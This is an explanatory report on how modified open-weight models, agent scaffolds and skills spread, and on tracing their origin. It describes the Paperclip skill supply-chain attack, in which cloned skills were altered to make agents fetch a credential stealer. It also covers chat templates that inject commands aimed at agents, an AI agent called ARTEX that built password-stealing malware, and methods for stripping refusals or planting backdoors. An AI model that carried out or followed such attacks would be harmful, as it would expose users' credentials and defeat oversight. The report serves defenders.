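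The tool doesn't explain the whole increase. It accounted for 54% of new originals in early 2026, or about 183 of the 338 a month. The other 155 or so were made with other or unknown methods, and that is still well above the earlier average of 89 a month. Some of those may also have come from the tool, since the method was unclear for 21% of all originals. But some people who used the tool would otherwise have done the same thing more laboriously. The earlier average also covers almost two years, so production may already have been rising before the tool came out.

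It seems clearer that automation kept people involved. Just under half of the tool's users made only one model with it, compared with 69% to 75% of users of fine-tuning methods.

The increase in models did not by itself lead to more applications. The number of new applications on GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, but growth began to accelerate months before the tool existed. 10a Labs links the acceleration to Ollama, which was becoming easier to use at the time. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, compared with 14% for direct downloads from Hugging Face, and 30% of the applications use models from the Dolphin family. Developers seem to choose whatever is easiest to install, and most of the thousands of other modified models have little effect on applications.

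The tool's author is Philipp Emanuel Weidmann. In an interview for NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), he argued that AI models are tools and that a few big companies shouldn't decide what those models may output. He is easy to identify, but he didn't make most of the models produced with his program and can't know what people do with them.

### Why deleting the original leaves the copies

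A compressed copy contains all the weights it needs to run, so it keeps working if the original is deleted. Most producers don't redistribute their own models, so the copies are usually in other people's accounts and may be on other sites. A producer who regrets a release can delete the original but usually has no control over the copies.

Even a thorough clean-up would probably miss some copies. Suppose there are ten files, the original model and nine copies, and a search has a 90% chance of finding and removing each one. The chance of removing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and any file that remains could be copied again. This calculation assumes that the removals are independent, which is too pessimistic if the files all share a recognizable name. But it also ignores copies that people have already downloaded, which NPR notes can run without an internet connection, where the developer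 can't see them.

When a model is copied, it can lose its download conditions as well as the names attached to it. Some companies ask people to log in or accept terms before they download a model. Sokhansanj points out that third parties who host the same model don't necessarily ask for this, so users can get it without leaving a record with the original developer.

Redistributors can lose their accounts too. After 10a Labs had collected its data, Triangle104's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face, including 936 compressed copies of models without safeguards. The study says these persist as downstream copies but does not count them, so some may be gone. Deleting a popular model from one account does not remove the copies held elsewhere.

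### Who would answer a message?

When someone needs to contact the producer of a modified model, how long the account stays active may matter more than whether it carries a real name. The account mradermacher has been active since January 2024, takes requests in public and has taken part in about 3,000 discussions. Someone who finds a dangerous flaw in one of its files knows where to report it and can reasonably expect somebody to read the report. About 640 producers, or 61%, have only one model, and many of them may never have looked at its page again.

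Models also usually lack a community that could pass on a warning. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) examined 1.12 million models from 247,838 authors on Hugging Face and found that only 8.5% had ever received a comment or a proposed change. The study contrasts this with open-source software, where people maintain the code continuously and can argue about individual lines. Most models are finished products that their makers rarely update.

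A redistributor may not be able to explain a problem, however. It didn't make the change that caused the problem, and with thousands of files to process, it may know only what the producer wrote about a model. It could still help, for example by naming the parent model, keeping the licence with the file, passing on warnings and refusing certain requests.

10a Labs argues that changes at a few large redistributors would affect more copies than action against individual producers. The numbers support this, at least initially. It is less certain how long the effect would last, because compression is routine and another account could take over as long as someone still had the full model. Researchers could test this by studying whether other accounts replaced Triangle104, which had made 11% of the copies, after it disappeared.

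## How do agent scaffolds and skills spread?

Scaffolds and skills are mostly text, so a person can copy one by pasting its folder into another project and change it with a text editor. Anthropic introduced skills in its Claude Code agent in October 2025, according to *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026). Within a year, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, put the number of skills on public registries and GitHub at more than two million, though many are near-copies of one another.

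### Inside a scaffold and a skill

The core of a scaffold is a loop. The program sends the model a task, instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with an answer or a request to use a tool, for example to run tests. If the permissions allow it, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop stops when the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a step limit.

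A skill has no agent loop of its own and needs a scaffold to load it. *From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) examined software-engineering skills on skills.sh, a large public registry. The main instruction file had a median length of 1,678 tokens, or roughly 1,200 words. About 31% of the skills included a folder of reference documents, 14% included a folder of scripts, and 15% declared which tools the agent may use.

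What a skill can do depends on the agent that loads it, as Xiong and Zhang (2026) point out in *After the Party*. An instruction to delete old files has no effect in an agent that can't reach files, but it could do a lot of damage in one with full access to a computer. Xiong and Zhang searched 64,324 skills on ClawHub, the registry for the OpenClaw agent, for text patterns, such as web addresses, that suggest such powers. They found at least one sign in 85% of the skills, most often of running commands (58%) or using a network (57%). These percentages are based on what the skills mention, which may differ from what they do when an agent runs them.

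### Copies with no link to the original

GitHub's "fork" function copies a whole project and records where it came from. Someone who downloads a skill and uploads it to their own project leaves no such record, and skills usually have no field for naming the skill they were copied from.

Gao and colleagues searched other people's GitHub projects for skills from skills.sh. By comparing names and text, they matched 3,709 copies to originals, and about 70% of the copies were almost word for word the same. Of the 2,462 copies that concerned software engineering, 53% never changed after being added to the project. For 40% of those unchanged copies, someone had since updated the original, so any corrections never reached the copy. When people did edit copied skills, the only content they often deleted was the licence and the statement of authorship. This removes the author's credit, though it may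 be mere tidying, since an agent doesn't need this information to follow the instructions.

Zhu and colleagues compared 137,470 skills from another registry. Only 14.6% were exact duplicates, but 66.8% had at least one close match, and 95.3% of the matching pairs had different authors. Grouping the matches left about 56,000 distinct skills. Some accounts republish other people's skills in bulk, but even without the ten largest accounts, 56.1% of skills had a match. A match doesn't prove copying, because two authors may have followed the same template, and it doesn't show which skill came first. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (2026) also finds widespread duplication among repositories of agent tools and concludes that counting repositories exaggerates their variety.

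In one pair of skills that Zhu and colleagues found, a user called zebbern had written the original, a skill for testing websites for a security flaw. A second author moved its 26 blocks of code into separate files and replaced most of the instructions with links, but kept the line that named zebbern as the author, even though deleting it would have been easier than either of those changes.

### What registries check

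Almost anyone can publish a skill. In January 2026, according to *Do Not Mention This to the User*, no agent vendor ran a central registry that covered all skills in use. Instead, two community sites indexed 98,380 skills from public GitHub repositories. Such a site can list a skill its author never submitted.

Vercel, a cloud computing company, operates skills.sh, a directory of skills. According to the site, the directory lists every public skill that people install through its free tool and ranks skills by number of installations. Outside firms audit the skills, and the site shows their results but excludes a skill only if it fails every audit. Vercel doesn't guarantee that the skills are safe, and the site's *Documentation* advises users to review them before installing. *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), a post by the security firm Trail of Bits, calls the distribution channels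 for skills "ship-first, secure-later".

Nearly every listing on ClawHub (99.8%) shows an owner, but this is an account name. On another registry, agentskill.sh, authors get "verified" by connecting their GitHub account. This shows that the same person controls both accounts, which helps against some kinds of impersonation, but not who that person is. Vercel's *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard* also explains that one skill can appear under several names because owners rename their accounts or move their repositories, so Vercel has to merge the counts.

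How users get updates to a skill depends on how they installed it. On agentskill.sh, an author can set the listing to update whenever they change the files on GitHub, and users receive the new version the next time they run the update command. People who pasted a skill into their own project have to go back and check for changes themselves.

ClawHub shows results from three automatic scanners, which disagreed about 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills that all three had scanned. To find out which scanners were right, Xiong and Zhang had two experienced reviewers judge 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner flagged about 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed a closer look, and the worst flagged 22%. The reviewers would also have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. These estimates apply only to a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers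 could match exactly, and a skill that needs a closer look isn't necessarily malicious.

Feedback from other users adds little, since 78% of the listings had neither a star nor a comment. Some evidence also disappeared during the study, when ClawHub stopped showing the text of comments and its public archive of skill files became inaccessible.

A registry could also test whether skills help. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (Chettupalli and Narahara C., 2026) points out that authors can resubmit a skill until it passes. Suppose a useless skill has a 5% chance of passing by luck. After 14 independent attempts, its chance of having passed at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. For the test to be reliable, the registry has to adjust for the number of attempts, which an author can hide by opening new accounts.

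### The cloned Paperclip skills

*Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, an August 2026 report by the security company Zenity, describes an attack that began with harmless copies. On 2 July, a GitHub user called karli-paperclip created an organisation called getpaperclipai, imitating the name of paperclipai, which makes a popular AI tool. The user copied the tool's whole repository, including several useful skills, into the new organisation.

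The copied skills appeared on skills.sh by 5 July, with their text unchanged. The attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the repository on 6 July and changed the skills themselves on 11 July. The new instructions told agents to download and run a program that collected passwords, access keys and other credentials and sent them to the attacker. The skills were already popular by then and reached eighth place on the site's trending list that day. Zenity Labs noticed them on 1 August. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours of hearing about them.

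The skills had more than 1.7 million installs in total, but the number of people who installed them may be much smaller. The total combines related skills, several with nearly 300,000 installs each, and one person may have installed more than one. If everyone had installed the same six skills, 1.7 million installs would amount to about 280,000 sets, and the same person could account for more than one set. According to skills.sh, the site removes duplicates every hour and then discards the data it uses to recognise them, so a computer that installs a skill again the next day probably counts twice. The total also includes people who installed the skills while they were still clean. Vercel has had to correct for attempts to inflate its rankings, but Zenity Labs doesn't report that this happened with these skills. Zenity Labs says it doesn't know how many victims there were.

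### Why one check is not enough

The Paperclip skills were safe to approve on 5 July, but six days later the same listing, with the installs it had already gathered, led to malicious instructions. A registry therefore has to check each new version, and users need a way to know which version it checked.

Checks also have to cover more than the main file. In the Paperclip skills, the main files described legitimate tasks, and the harmful command was in a separate setup guide. Some of the other skills contained no harmful command but directed the agent to the skill that used the guide.

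The harmful program was on the attacker's server, so the attacker could replace it at any time without changing the skill. Even a check of every file in every version of the skill could miss the replacement. *Technical Report* (2026), a study of threats from agent skills, lists outside addresses that can control an agent's behaviour as a separate category of risk. The best protection is probably to restrict what an agent may download and run, which is up to the deployer, not the registry.

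Zenity (2026) recommends running skills in a contained environment and watching what they do, and it launched a free service for this when it announced its findings. Running a skill can reveal a download that someone reading it would overlook, but only if the test triggers the download. The Paperclip guide, for example, mattered only when an agent needed to install or start the tool.

An outdated copy can be safer than a current one. People who copied a Paperclip skill before 11 July and never updated it avoided the new instructions, while those who updated promptly were exposed to them. With an ordinary security fix, updating promptly would be safer. People who copied the skills after 11 July may still have the malicious version, because the takedown didn't reach their machines. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, they have to remove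 it themselves.

GitHub verification wouldn't have stopped the attack either, because the attacker controlled the getpaperclipai organisation and could have connected it to a registry that required it. The people who wrote the original skills were much easier to find, but they hadn't written the malicious part.

### When a model writes the scaffold

People increasingly have models write scaffolds. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one model could write a scaffold that improved another model without changing that model's weights. The test used 3,900 questions, drawn from four sets, about what people believe or want. A simple question is where Anna will look for her keys if Ben moved them while she was out of the room. Harder ones concern what Anna thinks Ben thinks, or which goal best explains someone's actions.

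The builder, the model that wrote the scaffold, received a file of rules, some sample code and 195 questions with answers. It drafted a scaffold, tested it on those questions, studied the mistakes and revised it, running about five tests on average. A person then ran the finished scaffold on the full set of questions.

Most of the runs were attempts to improve GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, which scored 0.49 without a scaffold (1 would be perfect). With automatically designed scaffolds, it scored 0.76 on average and 0.91 at best. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 0.62 without a scaffold. A scaffold designed by people did slightly better than any of the automatic ones, at 0.94.

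GPT-5.4-mini could also help itself. The table shows the average gain over its unaided score in two coding environments.

| Environment | Scaffold by GPT-5.4-mini itself | Scaffold by other models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Codex | +0.17 (3 runs) | +0.31 (6 runs) |
| Cursor | +0.22 (3 runs) | +0.27 (30 runs) |

The difference on GPT Codex comes mostly from one strong builder, GPT-5.5, whose three runs scored between 0.87 and 0.91. The other three runs used Codex-5.3 and must have averaged about 0.71, a gain of only 0.22. Six runs are too few to read much into the exact figures. Still, the self-built scaffolds helped, whereas Li and colleagues had found that agents did worse with skills they wrote for themselves. One likely reason is that Qian and colleagues let the builder test its work on questions with known answers.

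It isn't always clear that the smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, became more capable, because many scaffolds replaced its reasoning with ordinary code. On one of the four sets, code and fixed rules answered about 94% of the questions. In one run, they answered nearly every question across all four sets and scored 0.88. The whole system improved, but part of what the builder had written was a program for passing these particular tests.

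### Who is the author then?

Qian and colleagues supplied the rules and the sample code, other researchers had written the questions, and the builder, a model, wrote the scaffold, often about a thousand lines. The builder is in one sense the author, but nobody can question a model and impose consequences if the answer is poor. The company that trained the builder usually doesn't know what any particular scaffold is for.

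The person who asked for the scaffold chose its purpose, could have read the code, and decided whether to use or publish it. That makes them seem the most sensible person to ask for an explanation, but they may not understand the code very well. Qian and colleagues found that a single logical error in a rule could change the score on a set of questions by tens of points. If somebody posts a model-written scaffold under an invented name, other users can't tell whether any person has read it. It would help them to know which model wrote it, what instructions the model received, and how the scaffold was tested.

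AI-written scaffolds can also spread without anyone copying the code. A person can pass on the instructions and the test questions, and someone else's model can write a new scaffold from them. The two scaffolds may do the same job but share almost no code.

### Easier to read, easier to disguise

A reviewer can read what a skill tells an agent to do, which nobody can do with a model's billions of weights. This makes malicious instructions easier to find, but only if someone looks. The harmful command in the Paperclip guide was in plain text for three weeks. The same attacker also published two harmful packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. Defenders identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour.

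Copied text is much harder to trace than copied weights. A fine-tuned model normally keeps traces of its parent, but a model can remove a skill's original wording in a single rewrite. In *SkillTrace*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite skills completely, then tried to match the rewrites to the originals. Comparing the overall wording identified 32% of the rewritten copies. Their own method, which also compares the order of the steps and the tools and files each step uses, identified 78%. However, it wrongly matched about 10% of pairs of skills that did the same job but were written independently, twice the rate of the simpler comparison, so a match justifies investigation but doesn't prove copying.

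Finding related skills doesn't show which of them are dangerous, either. Zhu and colleagues identified 22 skills that carried the same malware from an earlier attack, then searched for similar ones. Most of the close matches shared only the legitimate text that the attackers had copied.

Chen and colleagues argue that rewriting a skill's wording, code and procedure together takes nearly as much work as making a new skill, which should discourage people from doing it. The work is less of a deterrent now that a model can do the writing.

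## How much can these techniques change what a model does?

Capability techniques can have three different effects. A technique can make a model better at a task, as a good scaffold does. It can make the model more willing to help with harmful requests, as safeguard removal does. A model file can also hide malicious content, such as a program that steals passwords, while the model in it answers questions normally. Test scores measure the first effect, and the share of harmful requests that a model answers measures the second. Finding the third requires inspecting the file.

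The chance that a model carries out an attack when asked is the chance that it agrees to try multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests to carry out some attack and succeeds in 12% of its attempts. Someone who asks once succeeds 1.2% of the time. Removing the refusals raises this to 12% without making the model more capable. If the model could never carry out the attack, removing the refusals would make no difference. Real attackers can ask more than once, so refusals protect less than in this example.

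### Measuring ability in training compute

Ten extra points on a maths test may be a very different achievement from ten extra points on a coding test. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute (calculation) would have produced the same improvement.

Suppose a developer trains a model with compute C, and a technique then raises its score on some test. If the developer would have needed compute C′ to reach the higher score without the technique, then

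compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means the technique improved that score as much as training with five times the compute would have. The definition assumes the developer uses compute as efficiently as possible in both cases.

Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions involving dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so they consider the gain on these tests equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the compute used in the original training.

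They wrote "more than" because they had no larger model that exactly matched Toolformer. On a different kind of question, they compared Toolformer with OPT, a Meta model that took only about seven times as much compute. Toolformer beat OPT, so its gain there was more than 7, but it could be as large as the gain on the other tests. GPT-3 is also an imperfect comparison. Researchers found in 2022 that models of its generation were too big for the amount of text they were trained on, so a better-planned model could have matched GPT-3 with less compute. The gain may therefore be below 20.

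The table gives some of their other estimates. The last column is the cost of producing an answer with the technique, as a multiple of the cost without it.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 on three kinds of test | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | More than 26 on one set of language tests, less on others | None | 5 to 50 |
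| Step-by-step prompting | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 |
| An agent scaffold called LATS | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a second model | More than 26 on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Step-by-step prompting, the trick that players found in AI Dungeon, improved results on many tests as much as a ninefold increase in training compute would, and it needed no training. It made each answer about ten times as expensive, which matters to a company with millions of users but hardly matters to someone who wants one answer.

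These gains are often narrow. Davidson and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's method for training models to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions but none on many other language tests. Extra training compute, by contrast, tends to improve a model at almost everything. Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on results from other papers and ran no experiments, so they had more confidence in the general picture than in any single number.

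### What later measurements show

The figures are for models from 2023 and earlier. Developers have since built some of the techniques into their models. A reasoning model already writes out its steps, so asking it to do so probably adds much less than it did for GPT-3.

More recent experiments mostly report test scores. Li and colleagues' tests of skills and Qian and colleagues' tests of AI-written scaffolds show that techniques can still produce large gains. Converting these scores into compute-equivalent gains would require a series of similar models with known training compute, and the leading developers rarely publish that figure.

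Even the wording of a prompt can change a model's test scores. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluates an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. For its maths tests, CAISI used a short prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without the prompt, scores were 5–10% lower.

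If the gain from the prompt is in percentage points, the prompt greatly reduced the number of mistakes. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one of the tests, an error rate of 1.4%. Without the prompt, its error rate would have been roughly 6% to 11%. But the prompt may not have made the model much better at maths, because some of the difference could come from clearly marked final answers being easier to grade.

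### Why a safety test can go out of date

A developer usually tests a model for dangerous abilities before release. Suppose it decides that a model needs extra protection if it scores 50 or more on a hacking test. A new model scores 42, so the developer releases it without the extra protection. A year later someone posts a scaffold that adds ten points, and the same weights now score 52.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means applying the protection at a lower score than the one that seems dangerous today. In the example, a threshold of 40 would have been low enough. The right size for the buffer is hard to know because people can combine techniques, and Davidson and colleagues were unsure how much a combination could add. Some techniques also work only on sufficiently large models, so a test on a small model could miss how much a technique will help a later, larger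 one.

The tests may also leave out existing techniques. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used no special methods to get the best out of the open-weight models. AISI thinks it probably underestimated their maximum ability slightly as a result. CAISI didn't test any version of GLM-5.2 with its trained-in safeguards removed, and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. These limits are reasonable for an evaluation, but a modified copy may behave differently from the tested model.

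If new techniques make a closed model dangerous, its developer can add monitoring, restrict access or withdraw it. AISI points out that the developer of an open-weight model permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. It can release a safer version, but people can keep using the old one.

### How easily safeguards come off

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. If they run the model on their own servers, they can also screen requests and answers, look for suspicious activity and ban users. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without those server-side checks, and AISI says that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse the refusal training too.

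Qi, Zeng and colleagues, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), fine-tuned two models on small sets of harmful requests and answers, then tested them on other harmful requests. With ten training examples, the share of requests that got a clearly harmful answer rose from 1.8% to 88.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50% for a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion weights. With 100 examples, the Llama model's share reached 80%. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model, but OpenAI sold fine-tuning as a service, and the ten-example run cost less than 20 cents.

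They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards. After they fine-tuned the models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, the share of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for the Llama model. Someone who fine-tunes a model to write better summaries could make it less safe without meaning to or noticing. Weak safeguards in an anonymous model therefore don't prove that its maker wanted to remove them.

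People can deliberately remove a model's refusals without fine-tuning it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, describes a 2024 paper in which Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Disabling that part makes the model much less likely to refuse, but it can also damage the model's other abilities.

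### Can one unsafe parent spoil a merge?

In a merge, safety training is one more set of changes to the weights. Suppose it raised a certain weight by 2 in one parent model, and someone has undone that change in the other. An equal merge averages the two, leaving the weight raised by 1. Half the change might or might not be enough to keep the model refusing, and someone has to test the merged model to find out.

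In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues tested several popular merging methods and found that unsafe behaviour could pass from a parent to the merged model along with useful expertise. They also found a way to reduce the problem. Some merging programs use example questions to work out how much of each parent to include. Hammoud and colleagues added examples of harmful requests and safe replies, so that the program searched for a mixture that was both capable and safe. Someone who tests for safety while choosing the mixture therefore has a good chance of preventing the merged model from inheriting unsafe behaviour.

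In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found that, in small models, poisoned data with little effect on its own could create a backdoor once they added clean, contrasting data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Someone who tests an anonymous dataset, finds little wrong and combines it with good data could therefore end up with a worse model than the test suggested. It is unclear how often this would happen by accident, or in much larger models.

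### GLM-5.3 and its safeguards

In August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained it to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai considered the model so capable that it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards with selected partners. It then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets people modify and redistribute the model freely.

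Z.ai said it had added several layers of protection. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, list systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Critics told them that safeguards are harder to enforce once others can download and alter a model. For example, someone who runs GLM-5.3 at home to misuse it has no reason to install the screening system.

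Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Stokel-Walker describes another set of tests in which the researchers removed GLM-5.3's safety restrictions, and it then complied with every harmful request.

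GLM-5.3 was also tested on writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. It produced a working exploit for known browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12% (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, had 56 successes. The difference of six could easily be chance.

A model with a 12% success rate can be run repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 12% chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 72% of the time (1 − 0.88¹⁰). The figure would be lower if some flaws are easy for the model and others are impossible, because more attempts at an impossible one don't help. An exploit for a known flaw also mainly threatens people who haven't installed the fix.

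Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has defended restricting access to its own strongest models, so it has an interest in this comparison. But Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders. They also cite CAISI, which had independently called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model less than two weeks earlier.

The tests suggest that anonymous modifiers had fairly little protection left to remove. When simple techniques already work at least 64% of the time, a version with no safeguards saves an attacker some effort but provides little they couldn't already get. One Hugging Face user, Audnai, offers a modified GLM-5.3 and reports that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. That figure comes from a different test, so it can't show how much the modification changed.

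The earlier GLM-5.2 had stronger safeguards against openly malicious requests. CAISI found that it refused most of the 30 it was given, and that public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, often made its answers less detailed. However, it never refused to continue in ten longer tasks that involved building exploits without an openly malicious purpose. Removing its safeguards would therefore help someone who states a criminal aim, but wouldn't be necessary if they described the same work neutrally.

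### Malware in model files

Two discoveries on Hugging Face in November 2026 involved a simpler danger, files that attack the people who use them. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the first, which the security company JFrog investigated. On 24 November a new account published "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", a program for stealing passwords and access keys disguised as a fine-tuned version of a small Meta model. A settings file listed code for the user's software to run when it loaded the model. If the user had allowed models to run their own code, loading it would have started the program, which would then have sent what it found to a repository on Hugging Face.

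Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had created it. From the data it sent, JFrog learned that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had made the program. The data also included the agent's access key and a database password. Five hours later the same account, now under another name, published a second fake model. This one had no weights, and Hugging Face's scanners gave no warning. JFrog hasn't identified the person who was directing the agent.

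Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Only two posed as models, while nine were tests and two were for storing stolen data. JFrog found no sign of a real victim, so the only known harm was to whoever was running the agent. The harm could have been much worse if a company had loaded one of the models on a server that held its passwords.

A security researcher who calls himself Root0ne made the second discovery by scanning every public model repository on Hugging Face on 26 November. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that five of the 3,273,389 repositories were malicious, or about one in 650,000. All five were among the 226,310 repositories in GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp and Ollama use, so the rate for that format was about one in 45,000.

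An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the five, both labelled "uncensored". Each file contained a trojan, a program that lets an attacker control a Windows computer, placed after the last of the weights. Software that runs GGUF models never reads that part of the file, so the trojan did nothing by itself and the model worked normally. On 26 November Mir2k changed the chat template, a small program in the file that prepares each conversation for the model. The model then began every reply with a command that would start the trojan if the user ran it.

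A different account had uploaded the other three, which were identical copies of a small model, Qwen3 1.7B. Their template added false instructions whenever the user's message contained a phrase such as "What is". The instructions were aimed at agents that can run commands by themselves, so the attacker would not need to fool a person.

The five models had 2,428 downloads at the time of the report and 2,807 on Saturday. As with the Paperclip skills, the number of victims is probably much smaller, and here downloading a file wasn't enough to start the trojan. People who downloaded Mir2k's models before 26 November received the trojan without the command that started it. Hugging Face disabled all five models, but a copy of one was still available on Ollama.

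The scan gives a good idea of how rare this kind of file was on one day, but it can't measure all hidden content. Hugging Face had already disabled the 13 repositories in the JFrog case, for example. The free scanner that Root0ne released looks for extra data after the weights and for suspicious chat templates. A backdoor in the weights themselves, like those that Clarke and colleagues studied, would pass both checks. The rate per repository is also a poor guide to a particular user's risk, because an attacker can choose a name that attracts downloads. People looking for models without safeguards may be easy targets, since they already expect to get them from strangers.

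### Does the base model supply most of the danger?

Someone could accept all these results and still think anonymous techniques are a minor part of the problem. On this view, the danger comes mostly from companies that release very capable models, and a few changes by hobbyists matter little in comparison.

AISI's tests of hacking ability support this. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests that simulate attacks on whole networks. On the main one, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. In 2025 the gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months. The open-weight models achieved these results without special tuning or safeguard removal. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model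 AISI tested, occasionally refused a task, but a few more tries got past the refusal.

The models were also cheap to use. A full run of the network test cost about $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

New models have since raised the level quickly, with no need for anonymous techniques. ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and gives credit for partial progress. CAISI measured a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 and later 32% for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Baptista and Chen report 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Different testers may have used different setups, so the last number isn't strictly comparable, but an increase from 21% to 54% in about two months is large.

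However, partial credit can hide whether a model can complete an attack. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on about 20 on average. Removing Kimi K3's safeguards wouldn't have enabled it to finish these attacks. Safeguards matter more for GLM-5.3, which can sometimes write a complete exploit.

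This is strong evidence that the choice of base model matters a great deal, at least for hacking, but weaker evidence that later techniques don't matter, because AISI compared models with each other and didn't measure how much a better scaffold would add to any of them. In the network test, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble keeping a long plan going. A better scaffold might help a lot with the second problem, since it can store the plan and give the model a record of what it has already tried.

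Small improvements could also matter when the gap is so short. AISI sees the gap as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before others get similar abilities. If a public scaffold gave an open-weight model the equivalent of two months' progress, it would halve a four-month gap. Researchers could test this by running the same model on the same set of attacks with a basic scaffold and with the best public one, before and after safeguard removal.

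Evidence of harm is limited so far. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, knew of no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights were released. This counts somewhat against the most alarming predictions. But victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all, and a month is a short time for an attack to be planned, carried out and investigated.

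The argument about base models doesn't apply to hidden malicious content. Qwen3 1.7B is far too small to help a hacker much, and the danger in the three infected copies came entirely from what the uploader had added. The second fake model in the JFrog case was dangerous even though it contained no model.

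## Can the origin of a model or technique be traced?

Someone who wants to know where a model came from can read what its makers declared or compare its weights with those of other models. Declarations are easy to read but often missing. Weights are harder to fake, but interpreting them requires statistical analysis, and a weak analysis can lead to false accusations. Prompts have no weights to compare, so tracing them depends mostly on dated copies.

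### Missing and mistaken records

An uploader on Hugging Face can name a model's parent in a field called "base_model". The field is optional, and the site doesn't verify it. *modelDNA* cites a study by Horwitz and colleagues that found no documented parent for more than 60% of models. Hugging Face has asked volunteers to propose the missing entries.

In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 40.0% of publishers and 45.3% of developers named undocumented base models as an obstacle to tracing. Time pressure seems to cause this more often than secrecy does. Among publishers, 64% said that time pressure always or often kept them from documenting a model fully, while 13% said the same of competition. To verify a base model, respondents relied mostly on the site's tags and descriptions, which may be wrong. Only 24.0% of publishers and 14.7% of developers did a manual audit or inspected the weights.

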